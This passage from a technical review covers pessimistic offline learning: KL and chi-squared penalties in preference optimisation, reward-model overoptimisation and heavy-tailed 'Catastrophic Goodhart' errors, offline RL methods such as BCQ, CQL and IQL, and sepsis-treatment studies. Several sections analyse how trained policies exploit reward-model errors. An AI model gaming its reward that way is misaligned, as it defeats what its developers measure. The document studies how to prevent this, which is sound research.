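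A larger β would make the KL penalty equally strict in this case, but it would also limit how much training favours good responses that are common in the data. The table includes a separate case in which the reference model gives a response 10% of the time and the reward model correctly scores it one point above the rest.

| Penalty | Rare response, overrated by one point | Common response, truly better by one point |
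|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 0.1 | 96% | more than 99.9% |
| KL, β = 0.46 | 0.9% | 49% |
| Chi-squared and KL, β = 0.1 | 0.9% | 72% |

If rewards range from 0 to R, the KL penalty allows z to grow to about e^(R/β), whereas the mixed penalty limits it to about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

The training method that Huang and colleagues derive, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), needs no separate reward model. They obtain its loss by the same substitution as in DPO:

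$$L_{\chi\text{PO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\text{clip}\big[\beta\phi(z_w)-\beta\phi(z_l)\big]\Big)\Big],\qquad \phi(z)=z+\log z$$

Here z_w and z_l are the probability ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, and the clipping keeps the difference within twice the reward range. A chi-squared penalty alone can push a response's probability to exactly zero, where the equation linking policy and reward no longer holds. The logarithm in the KL term prevents this.

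### Why chi-squared divergence works as pessimism

Suppose a reward model has error e(y) on response y. The average size of its error on the new policy's responses satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e|=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[z\,|e|\big]\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[z^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^2]}$$

The last factor is the typical error on responses like those in the log, and training keeps it small. The factor before it is how much that error can grow under the new policy. Its square, C^π, is the average of z over the new policy's own responses, which equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence. Penalising chi-squared divergence therefore helps limit the policy's reward error. KL divergence averages log z instead, so it can stay modest while z² is enormous.

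Huang and colleagues use this to prove a single-policy guarantee for χPO. If J is the true average reward and n the number of pairs, then with probability at least 1 − δ, and ignoring constants,

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here π̂ is the learned policy, π is any comparison policy, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and V is a limit on differences in implied reward. As with the pessimistic rules for treatments, the data need to cover only the comparison policy well. Reaching this exact rate requires knowing C^π when choosing β. Otherwise, a weaker bound holds, with C^π in place of its square root.

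They illustrate the difference with four responses. The reference model gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives two rare responses 0.05% of the time each, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. The fourth response, which it gives the rest of the time, is also worth 0. In a log of 1,000 pairs, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare response appears, and a reward model may then score the worthless rare response as if it were the good one. With β at 0.03, DPO would give that worthless response more than 99.9% of the time. χPO, with the same reward model and β, would give the safe response 99% of the time.

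Raising β to 0.15 would bring DPO back to about 94% on the safe response, so tuning β helps a lot here. Huang and colleagues describe a more elaborate problem in which no value of β is enough. They also prove that a popular remedy, adding a term to DPO that rewards imitation of logged responses, does not in general give a single-policy guarantee.

### What fresh samples can replace

Song and colleagues object that the three-response example relies on preferences that are certain and on arbitrarily large reward errors. They show that DPO can fail even when its implied reward is almost right. In their example, the reference model again never gives y₃, and the implied rewards of y₁ and y₂ are each only 0.01 too low. With β at 0.1, y₁ and y₂ each get 90.5% of the probability they should have. The missing 9.5% goes to y₃, so the KL divergence from the reference model is infinite.

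They prove that DPO needs *global coverage* to guarantee good results, meaning that no policy, however bad, may make any response more than C times as likely as the reference model does. Language models formally meet this condition, but only with an extremely large C. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, at least one 200-token response must have a reference probability below 10⁻¹⁰²¹, so C exceeds 10¹⁰²¹. The bound on DPO's loss is proportional to C.

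Sampling from the current model relaxes the requirement. If a reward model's scores stay between −R′ and R′, the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty has a KL divergence from the reference model of at most 2R′/β. The reference model then needs to cover only policies within that distance. Song and colleagues prove that this is sufficient when the reward model is accurate on the logged distribution. However, with R′ at 1 and β at 0.1, a policy within that distance could still spend half its answers on a single response that the reference model would give less than once in 10¹⁷ attempts. Song and colleagues therefore conjecture that the KL penalty alone cannot provide a single-policy guarantee.

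Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) trains on logged pairs with the DPO loss and uses fresh, unlabelled responses to measure and penalise the KL divergence.

Moving probability to unseen responses can also be correct. In a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 features, Song and colleagues trained on comparisons among only 50 of them. The best response was not among those 50, but both DPO and reinforcement learning on a learned reward made it more likely, because the comparisons contained information about which features mattered. The logged preferred responses became less likely on average. When they removed the shared features, so that data about one response gave no information about another, DPO still moved probability to unseen responses, without any evidence that they were good.

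### Counting comparisons instead of responses

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, build pessimism into the reward estimate and use features to do so. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the numbers in a language model's last internal layer. Many sets of weights fit the recorded choices about equally well. Their method judges each policy by the plausible set of weights that gives it the lowest value:

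$$\hat J(\pi)=\min_{\theta\,\in\,\text{plausible set}}\;\theta\cdot\big(\bar\phi_\pi-v\big)$$

Here θ is the set of weights, φ̄_π is the average features of the policy's responses, and v is a fixed baseline, such as the most common features in the data. The estimate falls furthest for policies whose average features differ from the baseline in ways that the logged comparisons rarely cover. An unseen response can still score well if comparisons between other responses cover its features.

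Preference data can also lack coverage in a way that the hospital log could not, because responses can appear often in the data without any chain of comparisons connecting them. Suppose judges compare A with B 10,000 times and C with D 10,000 times, but never compare A or B with C or D. If the four responses share no features, the data contain no evidence on whether A is better than C, even though each appears in 10,000 records.

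Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which choosing the highest estimated reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1 regardless of the number of comparisons, while the pessimistic rule's loss falls roughly as one over the square root of that number. The pessimistic rule is hard to apply directly to a neural network because the network's features change during training. As a substitute, they suggest keeping the policy close to the original model, and they see their analysis as a justification for penalties that do this. The 96% example shows that the KL penalty can be a weak substitute when β is small.

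### Rare but enormous reward errors

An error of one point was enough to outweigh the KL penalty at β = 0.1. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study errors with no upper limit in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They treat the measured reward as true quality plus an error, which is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high measured reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

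For example, suppose that under the reference model the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises the average measured reward by at least about 10 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses raises the average by the same amount, with a divergence of only about 0.0003. This second policy behaves almost exactly like the reference model, so true quality hardly changes. If the chance of an error above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, the first policy would have a divergence of about 10.

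Kwa and colleagues also prove a result in favour of the KL penalty. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. The result depends on independence. They give a case in which errors average zero at every level of quality but vary only among mediocre responses. Selecting for very high measured reward then favours mediocre responses whose errors happen to be large and positive, and average quality returns to its starting level.

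They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but found none that could raise the average reward with only a small change to the policy. This evidence is limited because the models were small by current standards and the search could cover only a tiny fraction of possible sequences. Capping the reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but it would not have prevented the 96% outcome, where the error was only one point.

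### Pessimism from disagreement

χPO's guarantee assumes that the logged responses came from the reference model. Developers often train on UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose responses come from many models, including GPT-4. They cannot compute how likely GPT-4 was to write a given answer, so they cannot calculate the ratios that the theory requires.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali et al., 2026) avoids these ratios with a method called PEPO. PEPO splits the preference pairs into separate subsets and trains one model on each, using a version of the DPO loss in which the same recorded wins imply slightly smaller leads. To answer a prompt, it puts the models' implied rewards on a common scale, takes the lowest probability any model gives each response, and rescales these probabilities to add up to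 one.

Suppose three models give these probabilities, already on a common scale:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well covered | 30% | 70% | 65% | 30% | 71% |
| Unseen | 60% | 2% | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Other | 10% | 28% | 30% | 10% | 24% |

Averaging the models' probabilities would give the unseen response 22%, but PEPO keeps it rare if even one model gives it a low probability. A real prompt has too many possible responses to list, so PEPO draws a response from one model and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any model gives it, divided by the probability from the model it was drawn from. PEPO accepts 42% of draws in this example and needs more attempts when the models disagree more. Barla and colleagues also use a faster approximation that combines the models token by token.

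They prove a single-policy guarantee for the *tabular* setting, in which each prompt and response is a separate category. With |X| prompts, |A| responses and N pairs, the loss is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{*}\,e^{R}\,|X|\,|A|^2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

C* measures how well the unknown source of the data covers the comparison policy, and PEPO can be run without knowing C*. The theorem requires about 3.5 log(|X||A|²/δ) models, which is 35 for ten prompts, ten responses and 95% confidence. For 200-token responses, it would require more than 16,000 models, and |A|² would make the bound meaningless. Barla and colleagues used only a few models in their experiments, so the theorem motivates their method but does not cover the version they tested. Models that start from the same reference model may also share a mistake, which their agreement would hide.

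### Assumptions that language models break

Barla and colleagues say the main open problem is proving a guarantee that covers general models when the source of the data is unknown. χPO applies to general models but requires a known data source, while PEPO's theorem allows an unknown source but doesn't cover general models.

Longer responses weaken the guarantees even when the source is known. C^π multiplies across tokens, as importance weights do. If the ratio averages 1.05 per token over 200 independent tokens, χPO's bound requires about 17,000 times as many pairs as it does for the reference model. A ratio over whole responses also can't distinguish a harmless change of style from a move to answers that nobody has judged. Features could distinguish them, but only if they capture what judges care about.

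Most of these results also assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response has a single score. No set of scores can represent judges who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Huang and colleagues prove that when preferences can take any form, no method can achieve a single-policy guarantee. Even under Bradley–Terry, their bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards. A response that leads by five points wins more than 99% of comparisons, so it is hard to tell from comparisons whether its true lead is five points or eight.

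The proofs also assume that the set of candidate models includes the best penalised policy, and that training finds the best fit to the data. Real training takes a limited number of steps from the reference model, so it may stop before reaching a bad solution like the 90% policy, or reach one that the theory does not describe.

### When the KL penalty is the better choice

The 96% calculated above would be a good result if the reward were correct. Suppose the reference model solves a mathematics problem once in a thousand attempts, and a program gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. With β at 0.1, the best policy solves the problem 96% of the time under the KL penalty and 0.9% of the time under the mixed penalty. Strong pessimism is a disadvantage when a reliable check is available, because it limits rare good answers as much as rare bad ones.

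A developer may also value closeness to the reference model because that model has useful abilities that the reward does not measure. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) therefore count the penalty for departing from it as part of the goal. They prove that, with a pessimistic reward estimate and single-policy coverage, the data needed to bring the loss below ε grow roughly as 1/ε, compared with at least 1/ε² when the goal is reward alone. Cutting the loss from 0.1 to 0.01 then takes about 10 times as much data instead of 100 times. The result extends to preference pairs.

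This is compatible with Song and colleagues' conjecture, which concerns a KL penalty without a pessimistic reward estimate. Zhao and colleagues also prove that the coverage requirement is necessary for KL. They also reach the 1/ε rate for steeper penalties such as chi-squared, without pessimistic estimates or any coverage condition, because the objective then gives more weight to staying near the reference model.

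Two papers from May 2026 extend this work. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* treats single-policy coverage as necessary and sufficient for learning with a KL penalty. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* obtains the 1/ε rate for KL divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the reference model's responses instead of the new policy's. A developer can estimate this divergence from stored reference responses, without sampling from the model being trained.

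The faster rates apply when β stays fixed. A developer who cares only about reward would want to reduce β as the data grow, so that the penalty no longer suppresses good responses. But the data requirement Zhao and colleagues derive for KL grows in proportion to 1/β. The coverage of the best penalised policy can also worsen, because a smaller β lets that policy concentrate on responses the reference model rarely gives.

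## Simulator experiments: overestimated actions and the methods built to avoid them

Researchers can train a policy offline, then run it thousands of times in a simulator. They can compare the reward it earns with the value the learner estimated and with the reward the behaviour policy earned. Most of these experiments use simulated robots or video games, where a bad action wastes only computing time.

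### One agent acts, another learns from its records

Fujimoto and colleagues ran their main tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must hop forward without falling. They used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), then a leading method for continuous actions, such as the force applied at a joint. DDPG trains one network to estimate the values of actions, much as Q-learning does, and a second network to output the action with the highest estimate. Normally the agent (the program that chooses actions) also tries those actions and stores the results. In these tests, one agent did this, and a second agent learned only from the first one's records.

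| Dataset | How the first agent produced it | What happened to the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | It trained for a million steps with strong random noise added to its actions, and stored every step | It did worse than the first agent, and its value estimates were highly unstable |
| Concurrent | Both agents trained side by side on the same growing record, but only the first one acted, with mild noise | It did much worse in every trial, and its estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable |
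| Imitation | An already trained agent acted as an expert for a million steps | It soon abandoned the expert's actions and failed to learn, and its estimates diverged rapidly |

The concurrent test is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same records, so neither the amount nor quality of the data can explain the gap. The difference is that only the first agent got to try the actions it overestimated. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that a difference in the agents' initial policies was enough to cause the failure.

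The imitation result occurs because expert data contains few bad actions, so the learner gets little evidence about which actions are bad.

Gulcehre and colleagues measured overestimation on Atari games by running the learned policies and comparing their scores with the estimates. A standard form of Q-learning overestimated severely, and the problem worsened as they shrank the dataset. They then trained a network to estimate the value of the behaviour policy, using the logged next action instead of the highest-valued one. They chose the highest-valued action only when running the policy. This one-step approach reduced the overestimation by orders of magnitude. The two methods scored about the same with the full dataset, but the one-step method did considerably better with small subsets.

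### Restricting the choice of actions: BCQ and BEAR

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), the remedy that Fujimoto and colleagues proposed, first trains a generative model G to produce actions like those in the log. In each situation the model proposes n candidates, a second network ξ adjusts each by at most Φ, and the policy takes the candidate with the highest estimated value:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a_i+\xi(s,a_i)}Q\big(s,\,a_i+\xi(s,a_i)\big),\qquad a_i\sim G(s),\quad i=1,\dots,n$$

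BCQ imitates the log when it has one candidate and no adjustment, and becomes Q-learning when candidates and adjustments are unlimited. In the three-treatment example, a perfect model of the doctors would propose C 0.4% of the time. BCQ would choose C whenever it appeared among the candidates, which would happen for about 4% of patients with ten candidates each and 98% with a thousand. The number of candidates therefore limits how rare an action can be and still be chosen.

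BCQ also trains two value networks and gives more weight to the lower estimate in its targets, which penalizes states where the networks disagree.

BCQ was the only method tested that matched or beat the behaviour policy on every dataset. Plain imitation outperformed it only on the expert data. In a fourth dataset of 100,000 steps, the expert acted at random 30% of the time and with added noise otherwise, and BCQ did far better than this demonstrator. BCQ's drawbacks are that it needs four networks and depends on the generative model. With slightly different settings, it sometimes became unstable on another simulated robot after 750,000 or more training steps. Fujimoto and colleagues suspected that the generative model had begun to produce actions unlike those in the log.

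Bootstrapping error accumulation reduction (BEAR), from 2019, aims to constrain the support and leave the policy free to change how often it takes each logged action. It solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{MMD}\big(\mu(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

where Q is a cautious combination of several value networks and μ is the behaviour policy. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, is the largest gap between the two policies' averages of any function in a chosen class of smooth functions. BEAR estimates it from a handful of sampled actions. Such a small sample can reveal that the policy's actions lie far from the logged ones, but it says little about their exact proportions.

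That slack matters when a log contains data from both good and bad policies, because Gulcehre and colleagues warn that staying close to the average behaviour may then be a poor constraint. But MMD is exactly zero only when the two distributions are identical, so BEAR enforces a support constraint only approximately. BEAR also requires the developer to choose ε and to model the behaviour policy.

### Lowering the values of unlogged actions: CQL

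Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves the policy alone and changes the value estimates. In the main version that Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe, training minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a,s'}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

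Here y is the usual target. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it lowers the highest values, whether or not the log supports them. The term after it raises the values of logged actions. For a one-step problem with a table of values, the solution is

$$Q(a)=\hat r(a)-\alpha\left(\frac{p(a)}{\mu(a)}-1\right)$$

where r̂(a) is the recorded average and p(a) is proportional to e^Q(a). Actions that are rare relative to their estimated value lose the most. Applied to the hospital's records, the formula gives these values:

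| α | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.27 | −1.24 |

With α at 0.001, the learner still chooses C. With α at 0.1, it chooses A, but the value for C is far below any possible survival rate. In a sequential problem, values this low would also spread to earlier decisions.

The value of A rises slightly above its recorded average. This is consistent with CQL's guarantee, which puts a lower bound on a policy's average value, not on the value of each action. Kumar and colleagues prove that the α needed for the bound shrinks as records accumulate. The developer has to reduce α deliberately, because with α fixed, a log 100 times larger with the same proportions would produce the same table.

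Kumar and colleagues report that CQL often earned two to five times as much reward as earlier offline methods. It was also the only method they tested that beat simple imitation on several datasets collected from people. CQL has to evaluate unlogged actions at every training step, which makes it slow.

### Never querying unlogged actions: IQL

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids the maximum over untried actions by estimating it from logged ones. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, give its two losses:

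$$L_V=\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[\,\big|\tau-\mathbf 1[Q(s,a)<V(s)]\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big],\qquad L_Q=\mathbb{E}_{s,a,s'}\Big[\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

V(s) is a single value for the situation. When τ is 0.5, the first loss makes V the average value of the logged actions. A higher τ penalises V more for being too low than too high, so V moves towards the value of the best logged action. Both losses use only logged actions.

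For the morning decision between A, B and C, V is 0.596 when τ is 0.5, 0.600 at 0.9, 0.64 at 0.99 and 0.72 at 0.999. Q-learning would use 0.75. C has little influence on V at moderate settings of τ because only four records contain it. In the earlier example of the decision made the evening before, 65% of transferred patients survived, so IQL would correctly choose the transfer at the first three settings and wrongly choose fluids at 0.999.

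IQL still needs a way to turn its learned values into a policy. A common choice is *advantage-weighted regression*, which imitates the logged actions but weights each one by e^{κ(Q−V)}, where a larger κ favors better actions more strongly. This is quick and stable, but it can only redistribute probability among actions like those in the log. Wanjari (2026) adds in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* that IQL has no explicit way to detect gaps in the data and can end up merely imitating a patchy log.

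### Overestimated actions lie at the edge of the range

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) reports a simple pattern in the actions that value networks overrate. The researchers trained a value network using only logged actions from D4RL, a public collection of datasets for simulated robots, then searched for the action with the highest estimate in each situation. The table gives the average size of the actions as a share of the largest size allowed.

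| Dataset | Logged actions | Value-maximising actions |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged robot | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Robotic hand turning a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot, small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot, very large maze | 0.81 | 0.98 |

Q-learning's feedback loop can't explain this, because the training never took a maximum. The paper attributes it to how common networks extrapolate. Outside the range of their data, they tend to continue the trend learned at the boundary in a straight line. If that trend is rising, the estimated value is highest at the end of the permitted range of actions. A complex robot's action has many components, and an upward trend in just one can be enough to make the policy choose an overestimated action. Layer normalisation, a standard technique that limits how large a network's outputs can grow, hardly changed the figures.

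An extreme action can be the right one, so the table alone doesn't prove that these actions were bad. PARS, the proposed remedy, makes the estimates level off or fall outside the data. It trains the network to assign the lowest possible value to actions far beyond the physical limits, and combines layer normalisation with larger rewards so that the network distinguishes logged actions more sharply from others.

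The method assumes that unfamiliar actions are worse than familiar ones, which can be wrong. In one of the paper's illustrations, the true value increases with distance from the centre, but the data cover only the central region. Larger rewards with layer normalisation keep the estimates outside that region relatively low, although the best inputs are there.

### More accurate values do not always give better policies

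Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, take a more direct form of pessimism. They train two value networks and use their disagreement as the measure of uncertainty:

$$Q_{\text{low}}(s,a)=\frac{Q_1(s,a)+Q_2(s,a)}{2}-\beta\,\frac{|Q_1(s,a)-Q_2(s,a)|}{2}$$

With β set to 1, Q_low is the lower of the two estimates. When computing a target, the method moves the policy's proposed action a short distance in the direction that raises Q_low fastest. The target then depends less on actions with a high but uncertain value.

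They added this to TD3+BC, a simple method that maximises estimated value while penalising departures from the logged action. On the D4RL scale, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, the average over 17 tasks rose from 50 to 74, with gains on 15 of them. Most of the gain came from the mazes and the robotic hand. On nine walking, hopping and running tasks, the average rose only from 75 to 78. When they added it to a stronger method, the 17-task average rose from 79 to 84.

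Zhang and colleagues also ran each policy to compare its estimated value with the reward it actually earned.

| Task | Estimation error, TD3+BC | Error with pessimism | Score, TD3+BC | Score with pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, mediocre data | 133 | 17 | 48 | 46 |
| Running robot, mixed data | 341 | 16 | 91 | 92 |
| Medium maze | 110 | 79 | 11 | 87 |
| Large maze | 111 | 64 | 0 | 65 |

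On the running robot, pessimism removed roughly 90% or more of the estimation error, but the score hardly changed. In the mazes, the error fell much less and the score improved greatly. A policy depends on how the actions available in a given situation rank, so if every estimate is 100 points too high, the best action still ranks first. Estimation error is therefore a warning sign, but its size is not a measure of how much harm it does.

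Wanjari's 2026 method, Geo-IQL, reduces the reward in each record according to its distance from its ten nearest neighbours in the data. The score for the hopping robot on mixed-quality data rose from 80 to 99, and the two other robots' scores changed by less than two points. The hopping robot's gain is only about twice its standard error, because each method had five training runs and the results of ordinary IQL varied widely between runs. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce excessive pessimism by using targets that span several logged steps, which keeps the estimates closer to the value of the behaviour policy.

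### When the values are good enough

Park and colleagues asked what limits offline methods that already have some protection against overestimation. They trained value networks and policies separately, varied the amount of data for each, and compared the results across 15,488 training runs in eight environments.

One study found that how a policy was derived from the learned values often mattered more than how the values were learned. It compared advantage-weighted regression with a method that moves the policy directly towards higher values but penalises it for departing from the logged data. On one walking task with very varied data, the same IQL values gave a score of 99 with the first method and 191 with the second. The second method did better or about as well in 15 of 16 comparisons.

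Advantage-weighted regression makes poor use of the values partly because a few records can dominate it. If one record has a weight of e¹⁰ and 1,000 others each have a weight of e², the effective sample size is about 1.8. The method also stays within the range of the logged actions, whereas the alternative can go slightly beyond it when the values are higher there, so some extrapolation was useful.

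The exception was a large maze with rewards only at the goal, where the choice of value-learning method mattered more. Policies based on IQL's values scored between 12 and 24, depending on how Park and colleagues derived them, while those based on a simpler method's values always scored zero. The learner had to combine pieces of poor routes into a good one, which requires values that carry information back over many steps.

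Their other main finding is that the errors left after offline training often seem to come from situations the log does not cover. On six tasks, Park and colleagues compared the learned policy's actions with an expert's, both in logged situations and in those the policy itself reached. They then let the agents continue training online. In many tasks, the extra training brought the policy closer to the expert in the situations it reached itself but hardly changed its accuracy in logged ones, where offline training had apparently already learned about as much as it could.

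Park and colleagues therefore advise collecting data with wide coverage, even if that means including worse actions. In their tests, experts with noisier actions often produced more useful data than nearly perfect ones. Gulcehre and colleagues similarly found that, in a three-dimensional video game, imitation was best on an expert's records, but when a quarter of the recorded actions were random, it got much worse and their own method overtook it.

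Park and colleagues studied only methods that already address DDPG's failures, so their results do not show that overestimation is harmless. All three value-learning methods avoid querying unlogged actions, and every way of deriving a policy keeps it close to the logged actions.

### Good behaviour from the wrong reward

If pessimism keeps an agent near its data, the data may determine its behaviour more than the reward does. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the true rewards in the log with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on D4RL and robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer.

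On several hopping and walking datasets, explicitly pessimistic agents trained on these wrong rewards often beat both the behaviour policy and plain imitation, and in a few cases they beat agents trained on the true reward. They also stayed upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged that.

The explanation has two parts. Pessimism gives a low value to any future the data do not cover, so the agent acts as if it were solving a constrained problem:

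$$\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{\tilde r}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^{\pi}_{c}\le 0,\qquad c(s,a)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the data never contain }(s,a)\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here r̃ is the wrong reward, and the constraint requires that the policy never leave the data. Li and colleagues call this tendency a "survival instinct". The other part is a bias in the data. A hopping episode ends when the robot falls, so long episodes are mostly good. The agent has to stay upright to keep going without leaving the data.

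A small calculation shows how this can outweigh a reversed reward. Suppose hopping earns −0.5 per step under the reversed reward, the worst possible reward is −1 per step, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Hopping forever then has a discounted total of −50. An online learner would discover that a fall ends the episode and stops the losses, so it would fall at once. Li and colleagues removed the final step of episodes that ended in a fall before training on wrong rewards, so the log doesn't include what follows. A fully pessimistic learner assumes it would get the worst reward forever, a total of −100, so it keeps hopping.

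A good dataset can partly make up for a misspecified reward. Li and colleagues prove that, if the data cover the best policy, a sufficiently pessimistic agent can learn a nearly optimal policy when either the reward is correct or the data are biased strongly enough towards good behaviour. Removing bad records can therefore work as a safety measure. On a set of tasks with safety costs, they deleted every step that incurred a cost and trained ordinary pessimistic agents on the rest. These agents performed comparably to the best specialised method for each task, which was given all the data and the cost limit. The exception was a group of circle-running tasks, where the agents often incurred high costs.

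The result also makes benchmark scores harder to interpret, because a high score on the hopping task does not prove that a method learned from the reward. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control, to see how much of the score comes from the data.

### Where the protection ends

The effect weakened when the data contained many different ways to survive. On hopping and walking data from a mixture of policies, agents trained with wrong rewards generally did worse than agents trained with the true reward. Every episode of the running robot lasted 1,000 steps, so length did not indicate which behaviour was good. In most cases, agents trained on this robot's data with wrong rewards at best roughly imitated the data. When the running data mixed mediocre and expert episodes, agents did worse the further their reward was from the true one.

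The algorithm mattered too. CQL trained with wrong rewards failed almost completely on the walking robot's datasets, except on data from an expert, where every method did well. The proofs also don't account for how hard it is to find a policy that stays within the data.

The wide coverage that Park and colleagues recommend helps an agent cope with unfamiliar situations and find better policies when the reward is right. But it also means that training on a wrong reward can select from more behaviours, including bad ones. A developer should therefore want variety if they trust the reward, but may do better with a narrow set of good examples if they don't.

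Data can also be biased toward worse actions, as when doctors consistently overlook the best treatment. Li and colleagues warn that the same mechanism can preserve social biases, such as gender or racial bias, and that relabelling the records with a different reward does not easily remove them.

The part of the effect that depends on episode length has no direct counterpart when a language model is trained on single responses, because there is no later step at which the model could survive or fail. Pessimism could still keep the model near good logged responses when the reward is wrong. But preference data deliberately includes rejected responses, and if the reward model wrongly favours one of those, staying within the data will not prevent the model from choosing it.

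## Patient records: what retrospective studies of sepsis treatment found

Hospitals cannot try a half-tested policy on thousands of patients, so researchers who learn treatment policies from medical records must also evaluate them using medical records. Most of this work concerns sepsis and draws on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. The studies are *retrospective*, meaning they use records of past patients, none of whom received treatment on a program's advice.

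### The AI Clinician

The best-known system is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and four colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It advises on intravenous fluids and on vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, describe its design before criticising it:

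- The program cuts each patient's record into four-hour periods and assigns each period to one of 750 groups of similar measurements, which serve as the states.
- Each of the two treatments has five dose levels, including zero, so there are 25 possible actions.
- For each action, the program counts how often patients moved from each state to every other state. The counts form a model of how patients respond.
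- The reward is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not.
- The program finds the policy with the highest value in this model.

Komorowski's team repeated the procedure 500 times and kept the policy with the highest estimated value. They estimated values by weighted importance sampling, which rescales the importance weights to add up to one. The chosen policy's estimated value was far above every estimate for the doctors. It called for more vasopressors and less fluid than the doctors gave.

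The model needs a lot of data because it has 750 × 750 × 25 entries, or about 14 million. A similar extract from MIMIC-III contains 19,275 patients with about 13 decisions each, or roughly 250,000 in all. That averages 13 decisions for each pair of state and action, but doctors choose some actions more often than others, so some pairs have fewer.

Keeping the best of 500 policies can also inflate the result. If 500 equally good policies had independent, normally distributed estimation errors, the highest estimate would on average be about three standard deviations too high. The team tested the chosen policy on a second database from many other hospitals, which guards against this error but not against errors that affect both databases in the same way.

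### Little treatment for the sickest patients

A few months before the AI Clinician appeared, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) described how such policies go wrong. The team, three of whom also helped create the AI Clinician, trained policies on the 19,275 patients, using the same 25 dose combinations. These policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the most severe organ failure.

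Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively, and many of them die anyway. The log therefore contains many bad outcomes after aggressive treatment and almost no record of what happens without treatment. The learner selected the option with hardly any evidence, just as the learner in the three-treatment example selected C.

Confounding could produce the same advice. Suppose the log did contain many very ill patients who received no drugs, but doctors had withheld treatment because they could see these patients were already recovering. Withholding drugs would then look better than it is. Adding more records of untreated patients would fix missing support, but it would not remove the confounding.

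Gottesman and colleagues also tested how much the recommended treatments depended on how patients were grouped into states. They sorted patients into 100 groups with a standard clustering method, learned a policy, and repeated the process from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original one on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. The best treatment for a patient cannot depend on the random start of a clustering program, so most of these recommendations must have been wrong or arbitrary. Grouping can also introduce confounding even when the records are complete. If one group mixes sicker and less sick patients, the learning algorithm can no longer adjust for the difference between them.

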